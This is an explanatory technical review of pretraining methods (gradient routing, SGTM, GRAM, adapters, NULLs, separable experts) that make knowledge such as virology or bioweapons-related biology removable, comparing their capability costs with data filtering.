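*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a related method for notes inserted in the middle of a document. The model learns to write a short reflection on safety-relevant text, but it can't use the reflection when predicting the tokens that follow. The method also numbers those tokens' positions as if the reflection weren't there, so the model predicts the rest of the document exactly as it would without it. This keeps the model from relying on the reflection to predict the document, but also rules out any help the reflection could have provided. Training is also slightly less efficient, because each annotated document gets its own training sequence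 and padding fills the unused space.

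## What does it cost to confine one kind of knowledge to removable parameters?

In conditional training, every parameter still learns from every document. Modular pretraining limits which parameters learn from which documents, so that a developer can later delete some of what the model learned. In the first experiments with language models, in 2024, this made general performance clearly worse. A later method reduced the penalty to about 5% of the training compute, for a small model with one removable subject.

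### How gradient routing works

For each piece of text, training computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. The optimizer then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing multiplies this update by a mask:

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η · mⱼ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ

Here θⱼ is one parameter, η is the learning rate and L(x) is the loss on the text x. The mask mⱼ(x) depends on the text's label. When the mask is 0, the text does not change θⱼ, and if the mask is 1 everywhere, the rule is standard pretraining.

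Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Their main language experiment trained a model with 28 million parameters on 400,000 children's stories, in five steps:

1. They labelled a story as forget data if it mentioned trees, forests or woodland, which a fifth of the stories did.
2. They added 64 new neurons to each of the first five layers. These neurons were the module.
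3. During training, they masked the updates to the original neurons in those layers on words typical of the forget stories. The word "tree" got the strongest mask, and words equally common in all stories got none. The strongest mask was negative (−0.75), so the original neurons were pushed away from predicting such words.
4. After training, they deleted the new neurons.
5. They retrained the remaining network on 64 of the other stories, usually for no more than two steps, to repair damage from the deletion.

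The masks affect only the updates, so the whole network, including the module, still helps to predict every story. Cloud and colleagues argue that this leads to "absorption", in which the rest of the network gains little from learning forest words, even from unlabelled stories, once the module predicts them well. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal state. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although none of these had been routed.

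Applying the masks takes a negligible amount of extra arithmetic. Any cost therefore comes from the model learning less per step.

### The first results for general performance

In the story experiment, routing raised the loss on the stories the model was supposed to keep, and routing more data raised it further. Given an opening about a kind girl named Lily, which has nothing to do with trees, a routed model continued that she saw "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty", while a model trained on filtered data continued in fluent sentences.

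Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages. They routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows the loss on general web text and on a set of biology texts relevant to bioweapons.

| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
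| Bioweapons-related biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the module hurt performance on general text even more than on biology. Retraining on about 4 million tokens of web text, or 0.03% of the original run, repaired nearly all of the general damage. The last column also includes a short attempt to restore the biology knowledge with two documents, which left biology loss 0.18 above the starting point.

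The remaining increase of 0.03 on general text is the difference between the routed model before and after deletion. It excludes any capability the model had already lost by training with masks. Measuring that would require comparing it with a standard model of the same size.

### How SGTM masks differently

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Instead of adding neurons, it sets aside part of the existing network as the module, in every layer. Training then depends on the label:

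- On text labelled as forget data, the whole network makes the prediction but only the module learns.
- On text confidently labelled as something else, the module is switched off, so the general parameters get practice at working without it.
- On all remaining text, the whole network trains as usual.

The main change is where the mask acts. Cloud and colleagues masked the error signal as it travelled backwards through the network, so blocking it at one neuron also changed the gradients of earlier parameters. Suppose an earlier parameter affects the loss through two neurons, one inside the module and one outside, which contribute +0.3 and −0.5 to its gradient. The true gradient is −0.2, so training should increase the parameter. If a mask blocks the signal through the outside neuron, the gradient becomes +0.3 and training decreases the parameter instead.

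SGTM computes the full gradient and then discards the updates that the general parameters should not receive, so the remaining updates are correct. The earlier variant still let forget data update some parameters outside the module, including the output weights of the masked layers, but SGTM prevents these updates.

SGTM's module includes an attention head as well as neurons. When Cloud and colleagues tried storing knowledge in attention heads, deleting those heads greatly reduced general performance. SGTM may avoid this by training its general parameters with the module switched off.

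### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first tested SGTM by trying to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters. The training data was 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and their machine translations into Spanish. The removable module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of the 2,048 neurons.

With 1% of the Spanish text wrongly left unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter would have. But its final loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of training. Both models trained on the same English text once, and SGTM also processed more than 700 million tokens of labelled Spanish, so it used about 2.5 times as much compute.

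The 80% figure probably understates the gap, because the filtered model's learning rate was still falling at that point.

This is an extreme case because more than half of the training data was meant to be forgotten. A developer removing a narrow subject would spend a much smaller share of the training run on text that most of the network can't learn from.

### The 5% penalty on Wikipedia

The more realistic experiment trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, the removable module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with training on data passed through either a weak or a strict filter, for the same number of steps as the standard model. The weak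 filter removed only biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because they often contain biology.

To convert losses into compute, they trained standard models of four sizes and fitted a curve of the form

loss = α · C^(−β)

for each kind of text, where C is compute. The penalty is one minus the compute ratio, so at 5% a baseline with 5% less compute would have done as well. Because each point on the curve is a finished model, this method avoids the problem with learning rates in mid-run comparisons.

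| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, unfiltered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SGTM, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The 5% therefore applies to general knowledge (culture, geography, history and society) and is measured against a standard model trained on everything, including biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* gives the figure as 6% in two places. The calculation uses only the final losses, so the penalty does not measure slower training steps, although the paper describes it as the extra compute needed for the masking operations.

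The cost of SGTM is larger when it is compared with filtering than with the baseline. Both filtered models did better than the baseline on general knowledge because they used the training steps saved on biology to train on other articles. The weakly filtered model performed like a baseline trained with 110% of the compute and SGTM like one trained with 95%, so SGTM's effective compute was about 14% lower than the weakly filtered model's.

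Strict filtering was a poor trade-off in this experiment. It removed hardly any more biology than the weak filter, and its compute penalty in the neighbouring subjects was 67%, so a standard model could have matched it there with a third of the compute. SGTM removed more biology than either filter and kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict one, but its 38% penalty in those subjects was far worse than the weak filter's 7%. A developer who cares most about medical knowledge would choose the weak filter, if the biology it leaves behind is acceptable.

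Shilov and colleagues also emphasise that, at any given loss on general knowledge, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter. Being a weaker model overall therefore can't fully explain why SGTM seemed to forget biology. However, this comparison matches SGTM's final model with a filtered model partway through training, and a developer would normally let the filtered model finish.

The extra forgetting also added little security. Fine-tuning to restore the biology knowledge took 350 steps to reach the standard model's loss with both SGTM and the strict filter, and 325 with the weak filter. It took only 50 with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after ordinary training. When compared with partly trained filtered models that matched its general loss, SGTM needed about as many steps as the weak filter.

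The 5% figure is less precise than it looks. The weak filter replaced 3.7% of the tokens, which should improve general knowledge about as much as 4% more compute would, but the measured gain was equivalent to 10%. Dropping biology may have freed capacity for other subjects. If it didn't, the conversion to compute is off by several points, and SGTM's true compute penalty could be close to zero or twice as high. In a second experiment, which used articles on the military and warfare as the forget data, SGTM again removed the target knowledge better than either filter but had a higher loss on everything else.

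These results also don't show how much capability a large model would lose with SGTM. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest uses of gradient routing so far, on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. But the routed updates go into small adapters attached to a finished model whose own parameters stay fixed, so pretraining is unaffected.

### The same idea with a much higher cost

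Shilov and colleagues also ran the earlier variant of gradient routing on the Wikipedia task, with a module of the same size. At the end of training, its losses on both biology and other text were roughly those of the weakly filtered model after 20% of training. SGTM's general knowledge matched that of a weakly filtered model trained with about 86% of the compute. The two figures come from different calculations, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

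Most of the earlier variant's penalty thus came from its implementation. A developer who had tested only that version might have concluded that confining knowledge to a module wastes most of a training run. The comparison is probably fair to the earlier variant, since two of its developers, including Cloud, also worked on SGTM. Still, the earlier variant might have done better with settings chosen for this task, because its results are sensitive to which data it routes, where, and how strongly.

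A third method, which switched off the general parameters entirely while the model trained on biology, also did worse than the weak filter. It distorts training even more directly, because the module has to make predictions without the rest of the network.

### How label errors change the comparison

With perfect labels, SGTM has little advantage over filtering for a developer who only wants to remove one kind of knowledge. In the bilingual experiment, a filter that caught all of the Spanish removed it just as well and left a better English model. SGTM becomes more attractive when the labels contain errors. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it in the ordinary way. Under SGTM, an unlabelled document can still update every parameter, but absorption directs most of the learning into the module.

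Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge of Spanish leaked outside the removable parameters. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After deletion, its loss on Spanish matched that of a standard model trained on all the English text and just 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or 0.7%. For a filter, it would be 100% by definition. In this model, the largest they tested, leakage stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models.

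These percentages may be too low because deleting a module can make a model give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss even if the model retains the knowledge. The researchers corrected for this in their other comparisons by fitting one adjustment per vocabulary token after training, but not when measuring leakage.

A filter also discards useful articles that it wrongly flags. Shilov and colleagues cite the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*. To catch 98% of its targets, the classifier had to flag so many documents that only 44% of those flagged were actual targets. Using it would have removed over 8% of the training data.

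The bilingual experiment varied both kinds of labeling error. SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering for most combinations, but the gap shrank as the labels got worse. Its advantage in removing Spanish was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish text. However, the filtered models trained on less text in total, and using the saved compute to train them on more English would have made filtering look better.

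*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) argues for routing mainly on these grounds. From a graph by Cloud and colleagues, Nardo estimated that when half of the forest stories were labelled, routing raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5 and filtering raised it by about 0.3. A reader objected in a comment that leading developers care most about performance, where routing does worse. SGTM weakens that objection but doesn't remove it, because filtering still produced the better general model.

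### What the model knows before deletion

SGTM's standard settings work badly if a developer wants to keep the module for some users, such as vetted biologists. Even before the module was deleted, the Wikipedia model had an 85% penalty on biology, because only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer could learn from the biology articles. Nardo had also warned that if a module is too small, the knowledge that doesn't fit will spill into the rest of the network.

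Shilov and colleagues got much better results before deletion by enlarging the module to 256 neurons per layer and letting biology data update the token embeddings and some of the layers' output weights. The penalty on biology fell to 30%, the penalty in neighbouring subjects was 3%, and general knowledge was 1% better than the baseline. These changes also weakened removal, with a biology penalty of 88% after deletion instead of 99%.

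### Three sources of cost

Confining knowledge to a removable module can weaken a model in three ways. The module takes up capacity that could have held general knowledge. The general parameters miss what they could have learned from the routed text, which includes grammar and common facts as well as biology. Deleting the module can also break connections that the rest of the network relied on.

The first two can be estimated for the Wikipedia model. In a standard layer, about a third of the parameters belong to attention and two thirds to the neurons, so the module's share was

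(1/3) · (1/32) + (2/3) · (1/64) ≈ 2%

Losing 2% of the parameters should hurt performance about as much as losing 2% of the compute. The general parameters also learned nothing from the 3.7% of tokens labelled as biology. These two losses add up to a little under 6%, close to the measured penalty, without assuming any damage from deletion itself. The match could be a coincidence, since biology articles probably teach a model less about other subjects than the average article does.

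Damage from deletion is the easiest of the three to isolate because researchers can test the same model before and after. The damage was very large in the 0.7-billion-parameter model until retraining repaired it. In the story experiment, Cloud and colleagues also trained a control model with the extra neurons but no routing, and deleting those neurons had almost no effect. So the damage comes from losing what routing stores in the module rather than from having fewer neurons.

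The experiments separate the other two sources less well. Some versions of SGTM set aside the same number of heads and neurons but let biology data update more of the network, and they ended with better general knowledge. This suggests that withholding those updates reduces general knowledge, although these versions also deleted fewer parameters. Roland and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from their children's-story models. Letting the core parameters learn from all of the specialised text instead of none raised the compute ratio on core data from 0.90 to 0.97. It also raised the ratio on forget data from 0.69 to 0.89, so the updates that helped general performance also spread the knowledge that was supposed to stay in the modules.

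Researchers could measure how much capability SGTM loses from reduced capacity by adding one more control, a standard model trained on all of Wikipedia with one fewer attention head and 64 fewer neurons in each layer.

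## Can one training run hold several removable modules at no cost?

SGTM sets aside space for one removable subject. Roland and colleagues' method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each of several subjects its own module. In the main test on real text, GRAM predicted general text about as well as a standard model whose training stopped 4% early. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers mixed the training data rather than from the modules. With every module on at once, the gap was more than twice as large.

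### How GRAM trains its modules

Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, contains an attention mechanism and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM has a large core MLP in every layer and a much smaller MLP for each specialised subject. It adds their outputs together:

output = core(x) + Σ mᵢ · moduleᵢ(x)

Here x is the input to the block, and mᵢ is 1 when module i is on and 0 when it is off. GRAM has no learned router. The data's label determines which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses which to turn on afterwards.

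The label also determines which parameters learn from a batch. In the table, "core" covers everything outside the modules, including attention.

| Batch | What is on | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General text, most batches | Core | Core |
| General text, the rest | Core and one random module | Core and that module |
| Specialised text, some batches | Core and the subject's module | Core and that module |
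| Specialised text, the rest | Core and the subject's module | The module only |

Two probabilities control how often each case occurs. Auxiliary spread is the share of specialised batches that update the core as well as the module. Core robustness is the share of general batches for which a random module is on. A third setting, the auxiliary factor, controls how often the specialised text appears relative to its natural share. Because total compute is fixed, raising this factor reduces the amount of general text used in training.

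Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes the general parameters as frozen while the model learns from virology text, which would mean an auxiliary spread of zero. In the main experiments, however, the general parameters also learned from some of the specialised batches: 30% in the runs on children's stories and 50% in the runs on real text.

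### How strictly to separate the modules

Roland and colleagues tested these settings on models with 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved performance on general stories and raised the compute ratio on retained topics (those whose module was on) from 0.88 to 1.04. But it also made removal easier to undo. After a short fine-tuning attack, the ratio on removed topics was 0.78 with a spread of 0 and 0.97 with a spread of 1, where the attacker recovered nearly all of the removed capability.

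The network's score on general stories also depended on core robustness. At 0, the modules never trained on general stories, and the network scored 0.98 with every module off but only 0.87 with one module on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 0.93 in both settings. At 1, the core never trained alone, and the score with all modules off fell to 0.79.

Much of the drop in general-text performance in this experiment therefore came from keeping the network usable with modules either on or deleted. A developer who planned to delete every module could set core robustness to zero and lose about 2% instead of 7%, with slightly weaker removal. But that network would be a noticeably worse general model whenever a module was on.

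### Four removable topics in children's stories

The main story experiment used two million stories on 48 topics. Four topics each had their own module: deadlines, aliens, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them.

GRAM's compute ratio was 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on retained topics, while the filtered models averaged 0.96 on both. With three runs per method, the 90% intervals extended 0.015 to 0.03 on either side of these averages, so the differences could be noise. When neither method had access to any of the four topics, the ratios on general stories were closer, at 0.940 for GRAM and 0.946 for filtering.

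The loss from removing a topic depends heavily on the topic. A filtered model that had never read a story from the bygone-eras category reached 0.90 on such stories, while one that had never read a story from the deadlines category reached 0.64 on those. GRAM's results were almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.61. A model can evidently learn most of what it needs to write about the past from other stories.

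In a separate test with 4 to 20 removable topics, the ratio on general stories stayed at about 0.88, and retained topics scored between 0.89 and 0.91. The ratio was already about 0.88 with four topics, so the number of modules can't explain the drop from 0.94. The data mix is a more likely reason. Removable topics always made up 20% of the training tokens here, whereas four of 48 topics would normally make up about 8%, so the network was trained on less general text.

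Twenty modules also take up a lot of memory. Each had about 1.6 million parameters, so together they had more parameters than the baseline model.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The realistic test used models with 800 million parameters and about 16 billion tokens of general text. Educational web pages made up 83% of the training data, code 15% and general scientific papers 1%. The last 1% was specialised text, split equally between virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Roland and colleagues included the general papers so that a virology module would have to learn virology, not just the layout of a scientific paper.

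The table gives compute ratios from Roland and colleagues' project page, averaged over five configurations, one with no specialised subject and four with one subject each. Higher is better in the first two columns, and lower is better in the last two.

| Method | General text | Retained subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
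| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Filtering plus adapters | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

MaxEnt is meant to erase knowledge after ordinary training by making the model's predictions on the forget data as uncertain as possible. The adapters, described below, are small add-ons trained after the main model.

On general text, the 90% intervals for the first three methods extend 0.04 to 0.05 either side of the estimates. This experiment alone therefore can't establish that GRAM is worse than filtering, or even than standard training.

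Filtering's low score on retained subjects is surprising, since the filtered virology model trained on the same virology papers as the baseline. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM did better because it learned from all four subjects and some of that knowledge carried over. But they also trained GRAM on the specialised text at three or four times its natural share. The way the filtered models processed their data probably lowered their score too, as explained below. The 0.14 difference should therefore not be counted as an advantage of modules.

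The average for removed subjects also covers a wide range of scores. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Lisp was almost completely removed, but the network still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did three quarters of the way through training, presumably because general text about computing teaches much of the same material.

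In a 2025 forum discussion, Sanderson wrote that models trained on filtered data were known to resist attempts to restore the missing knowledge, but that he knew of no similar tests for gradient routing. GRAM's results mostly resolve this objection. Fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens per subject raised the ratio by 0.09 for GRAM, 0.05 for filtering and 0.45 for MaxEnt, so GRAM resisted the attack slightly less well than filtering and far better than MaxEnt. An attacker with much more data would recover more from any of these models.

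### What one run saves

Training all five of GRAM's configurations took as much compute as one standard run, while filtering took five runs. The saving grows with the number of versions a developer wants. Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate run for each. Nardo made a similar argument for gradient routing in 2025, before GRAM existed.

The fivefold saving applies only to a developer who would otherwise train five models. A developer who wants a single public model without virology needs only one filtered run, which also produces a slightly better general model.

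GRAM also uses more parameters than a standard model. In the 800-million-parameter test by Roland and colleagues, each module had 49 million parameters, so turning one on made the MLPs 10% larger and the whole model about 6% larger. Keeping all four modules in memory added about 25% to the model's size, which is still much less than storing the five separate models that filtering requires.

These figures exclude engineering effort. Each module needs its own optimizer, and the training code has to prevent updates meant for one module from changing another. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers may prefer to avoid this complexity.

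### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To find out how the capability loss changes with model size, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes. They increased the training data in line with the Chinchilla rule, an estimate of the best balance between model size and data for a given amount of compute. They kept the specialised text at 1% of the size of the general text. The table shows compute ratios on general text for versions that kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

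| Parameters | General tokens | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering plus adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.0 billion | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.907 |
| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.885 |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.880 |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.904 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 0.991 | 0.960 | 0.948 |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 0.969 | 0.943 | 0.934 |
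| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 0.977 | 0.957 | 0.942 |

The results for the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs and the rest are averages of three, but the methods rank in the same order at every size. On average, GRAM scores two points below filtering and a little over one point above the adapters. Such a consistent order would rarely arise by chance, so GRAM probably does lower general performance slightly more than filtering in this setup.

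The capability loss does not appear to grow with model size. It may not shrink either, even though larger models score higher. Most of the improvement comes between 400 and 800 million parameters, where all three methods gained four or five points. The methods are compared with the same baseline at each size, so a slightly weak baseline at 800 million parameters would produce the same jump.

Removal became more effective relative to a baseline of the same size as the models grew. GRAM's ratio to that baseline on removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and filtering's fell from 0.67 to 0.42. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

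### An anomaly caused by the order of the data

In the scaling experiment, the virology score of the GRAM model with 5 billion parameters looks too good. With its virology module on, the model scored 1.506, equivalent to training the baseline about 50% longer, while the model with 2 billion parameters scored 1.018.

Roland and colleagues trace the jump to a change in how they processed the data. A large batch usually doesn't fit on the hardware at once, so training goes through it in pieces and adds up the updates before changing any parameters. In the smaller GRAM models, all the pieces in a step got the same treatment, so a step might contain only virology or only general text. This weakened what the modules learned, so the researchers compensated by showing the models specialised text more often. For the largest model, they mixed kinds of text within each step, which removed the problem,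 but they kept the extra specialised text. They expect a model with better settings would have scored about the same as filtering and the adapters, which reached 1.01 and 1.05.

The baseline models used mixed steps at every size, so the comparison at the smaller sizes was unfair to all the other methods. A check with 200-million-parameter models shows the size of this effect.

| Model | General text | Retained subjects |
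|---|---|---|
| Standard, separate steps | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Standard, mixed steps (the baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRAM, separate steps | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GRAM, mixed steps | 0.99 | 1.11 |

The standard model did 5% worse on general text and 24% worse on specialised subjects when it processed its data in separate steps, even though it had no modules. That would explain why the filtered models did so poorly on the subjects they were supposed to keep. When GRAM and the standard model processed their data in the same way, GRAM was only one point behind on general text.

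Each row is a single run, so a one-point difference means little. Still, this is the cleanest comparison of GRAM with standard training, because these GRAM models also saw no extra specialised text. It suggests the true penalty on general text could be closer to 1% than the 4% measured at 800 million parameters.

The extra specialised text may also explain part of the 4.3% shortfall at 5 billion parameters. If it appeared slightly more than three times as often as it naturally would, it took up about 3.2% of training instead of 1%. That left about 2.2% less for general text, which would account for half of the shortfall. However, the filtered model lost 2.3% without the extra specialised text, so single runs at this size may differ by a couple of points.

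### Adapters added to a filtered model

A simpler method did almost as well: train a model on filtered data, freeze it, and then train a low-rank adapter (usually called LoRA) for each specialised subject. Each adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix in the frozen model, so it can change the model's behaviour with relatively few new parameters. Deleting the adapter restores the frozen model exactly.

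Roland and colleagues gave the adapters as many parameters as GRAM's modules and kept the total compute equal. In the realistic test, the adapters were slightly better than GRAM on retained and removed subjects and one point worse on general text. All these differences, except the one after the fine-tuning attack, were small compared with the noise or the effect of the settings.

The adapters did worse on the children's stories, with a ratio of 0.84 on general stories against GRAM's 0.94. Training the adapters uses compute that would otherwise go into the general model. This probably mattered more for the stories because the specialised topics made up a larger share of the data. On real text, specialised data was so scarce that the adapters needed little training. Roland and colleagues say that setting favours adapters, and they cite earlier work suggesting that adapters may lack the capacity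 for longer training.

The type of module seems to make little difference. In a test with 100-million-parameter models, GRAM performed about the same with adapters as with small MLPs, and so did the fine-tuning method. The results depended instead on whether the specialised training happened during or after pretraining.

Roland and colleagues reported in an earlier conference abstract that their method preserved capabilities better than LoRA. In the later results, the two methods are much closer to a tie, except when a developer combines several subjects or lacks complete labels.

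### All the modules on at once

A user with access to every subject needs all the modules together, a combination that never occurred in the main training runs. The table shows how the 800-million-parameter models performed with that combination.

| Method | General text, virology on | General text, all on | Virology, virology on | Virology, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.985 | 0.948 |
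| Filtering plus adapters | 0.948 | 0.761 | 0.951 | 0.780 |

GRAM's performance degraded far less than that of the adapters, whose combined changes interfered with each other. Roland and colleagues conclude that turning on several GRAM modules does not degrade performance. That is roughly true for virology, but on general text the shortfall against standard training rose from 4% to about 10%. The size of that increase is uncertain because the 90% intervals for GRAM's two general-text scores overlap slightly.

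This result is awkward for access control, because the most trusted users would get the model with the worst general performance. That model would also take more compute to run, because all four modules would be active. Training with several modules active at once some of the time might solve the performance problem. A developer could also give fully trusted users a separate standard model, but that would require a second training run.

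### When half of the labels are missing

All of these results come from training runs in which every text had a correct label. Roland and colleagues also trained 400-million-parameter models after removing half of the labels. Filtering and the adapters treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM switched on and updated the core and every module when training on it.

With all the specialised subjects removed, GRAM's ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. This is probably because the modules absorbed the unlabelled text, as with SGTM. After a fine-tuning attack, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76 while the other two hardly changed, so its advantage shrank from 0.25 to about 0.09.

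GRAM's better removal came with some loss of general performance: its ratio on general text was 0.957, against 0.986 for the others. Part of that gap is due to the other methods' incomplete removal, because virology papers that a filter misses also help a model predict general text. A filter with perfect labels scored only 0.92.

To get these results, the researchers had to change the architecture, reducing the core to 95% of the baseline's MLP and each module to 1.25% so that the core and modules together matched the baseline's size. They also removed labels without regard to what a text was about. A real classifier makes more mistakes on some texts, such as a biology review that mentions a dangerous virus only in passing. Modules might absorb such texts less well, which Roland and colleagues list as a question for future work.

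### Does removal really cost nothing?

Anthropic reports that "this removal did not degrade general performance", which is accurate for the deletion itself. In one test, Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a factor raised gradually from 0 to 1. The ratio on the module's subject rose steadily, while the ratio on general text stayed flat. GRAM therefore avoids the damage that deletion caused in the early gradient-routing experiments.

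GRAM probably loses some capability compared with a standard model, though. The estimated loss on general text is equivalent to 1% of the training compute in the cleanest comparison, 4% in the main test and 6% on the children's stories. The loss is likely to be higher when more of the data is specialised. It was 12% when the removable topics made up a fifth of the training tokens, although part of this came from having less general text to learn from. A developer who wanted to confine all of biology and chemistry could be closer to this case than to the 1% in the realistic test.

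All of these figures are based on loss. Roland and colleagues gave no benchmark scores, so it isn't known whether GRAM models reason or write code as well as standard models with the same loss. Average loss on general text can also hide worse performance on a small part of it. When SGTM removed biology, performance fell far more in medicine and chemistry than in general knowledge. The GRAM results include no separate scores for related subjects, such as general biology after virology was removed.

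A few example sentences suggest where such damage might occur. In one about a dormant herpes virus, removing virology made the model worse mainly at predicting terms such as "latency", "viral" and "expression", the last of which is a basic term throughout genetics. Roland and colleagues say general biology and virology may be too closely connected for any method to separate, including data filtering.

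It is also unclear whether the modules can still be removed cleanly after later training. If training the model as an assistant updates the whole network, specialised knowledge could spread into the core, or the core could come to depend on a module. Roland and colleagues have not tested this, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model.

The modules in these experiments hold knowledge of a subject, which is comparatively easy to separate. Virology papers form a distinct collection, and most other text doesn't depend on them. Politeness or honesty matters in text on every subject, so a module for either would have no distinct collection to train on. GRAM's small capability loss is therefore poor evidence about how much capability would be lost with a module for values or norms.

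A reader of the forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also asked whether GRAM would still help once models could keep learning and work out the missing knowledge. The reply was that the question applies equally to data filtering, and that both would still help. A model that had to learn virology from its prompt would need to read a huge amount of text, and the developer of a closed model could monitor that text and intervene. This answer is weaker for models that anyone can download, because nobody would be monitoring the prompts.

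### A removable part for every article

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which becomes impractical for thousands of subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method, NULLs, that made each of about six million Wikipedia articles separately removable.

The model had one billion parameters. Each layer had 500 shared neurons, which were always on, and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, a random number generator seeded with the article's title chose a fixed selection of 100 neurons from the pool. Selections could overlap, so there were practically unlimited possible selections. To remove an article, a developer stops using its selection.

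Unlike GRAM, NULLs lets the shared neurons learn from everything. Ghosal and colleagues argue that facts separate by themselves, because the shared neurons receive updates from every article, many of which conflict, while each neuron in the pool is on for only about 1% of articles. The pool neurons selected for an article therefore learn its unique facts first, leaving little for the shared neurons to learn. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons. In tests, switching to the pool neurons selected for the most similar article removed facts unique to the original article about as well as retraining without it.

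This design should avoid the cost of withholding updates from the general parameters, and Ghosal and colleagues found no loss on benchmarks.

| Benchmark | NULLs | Standard model of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 42.8 | 43.4 |
| WinoGrande | 53.0 | 51.0 |
| PIQA | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Average | 56.0 | 55.5 |

The test could have missed a real loss of two points, because each average has a reported standard deviation of 1.3 points. On WinoGrande, which offers two options per question, both models were barely better than guessing, so that benchmark could hardly have shown a loss.

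In a second test, NULLs recalled facts from individual articles about as well as the standard model. But in ordinary use, the model has to select the neurons itself by finding the article most similar to the prompt, so a question that draws on several articles gets the neurons of only one. Fill-in-the-blank questions written from single articles can't measure how much this hurts performance.

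## Do models built from separable experts match ordinary training?

GRAM and NULLs both add removable neurons to a core that is always on. A developer could instead build most of the network out of removable parts. A mixture of experts, which large models such as StepFun's already use, could be a starting point, but it helps with removal only if each expert covers a known subject. Training experts that way may produce a weaker model.

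### Experts that specialise by themselves

The experts in each layer are MLPs, and the router is a small trained matrix that scores them for the current token. The layer adds up the weighted outputs of the highest-scoring experts:

output = Σ pᵢ(x) · expertᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest pᵢ(x)

Training usually also includes a load-balancing term, which penalises the router for using some experts much more than others. The experts specialise, but rarely in categories a developer would choose. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens by the experts that processed them in a standard mixture of experts. The groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so every document drew on experts from many groups.

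*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the neurons within the experts of six models that contributed most to each kind of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Individual neurons therefore specialise by subject, but the neurons for one subject are in experts that are also used for other subjects. Even among neurons important to only one subject, between a sixth and a third were outside the experts where that subject was over-represented. Deleting a whole expert would probably damage several subjects without fully removing any of them.

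The alternative is to tie each expert to known data, using each document's label to determine which expert trains on it. Deleting an expert should then remove most of what the model learned from that data. However, each expert trains on less text, and the model can't freely route each token to the experts that predict it best.

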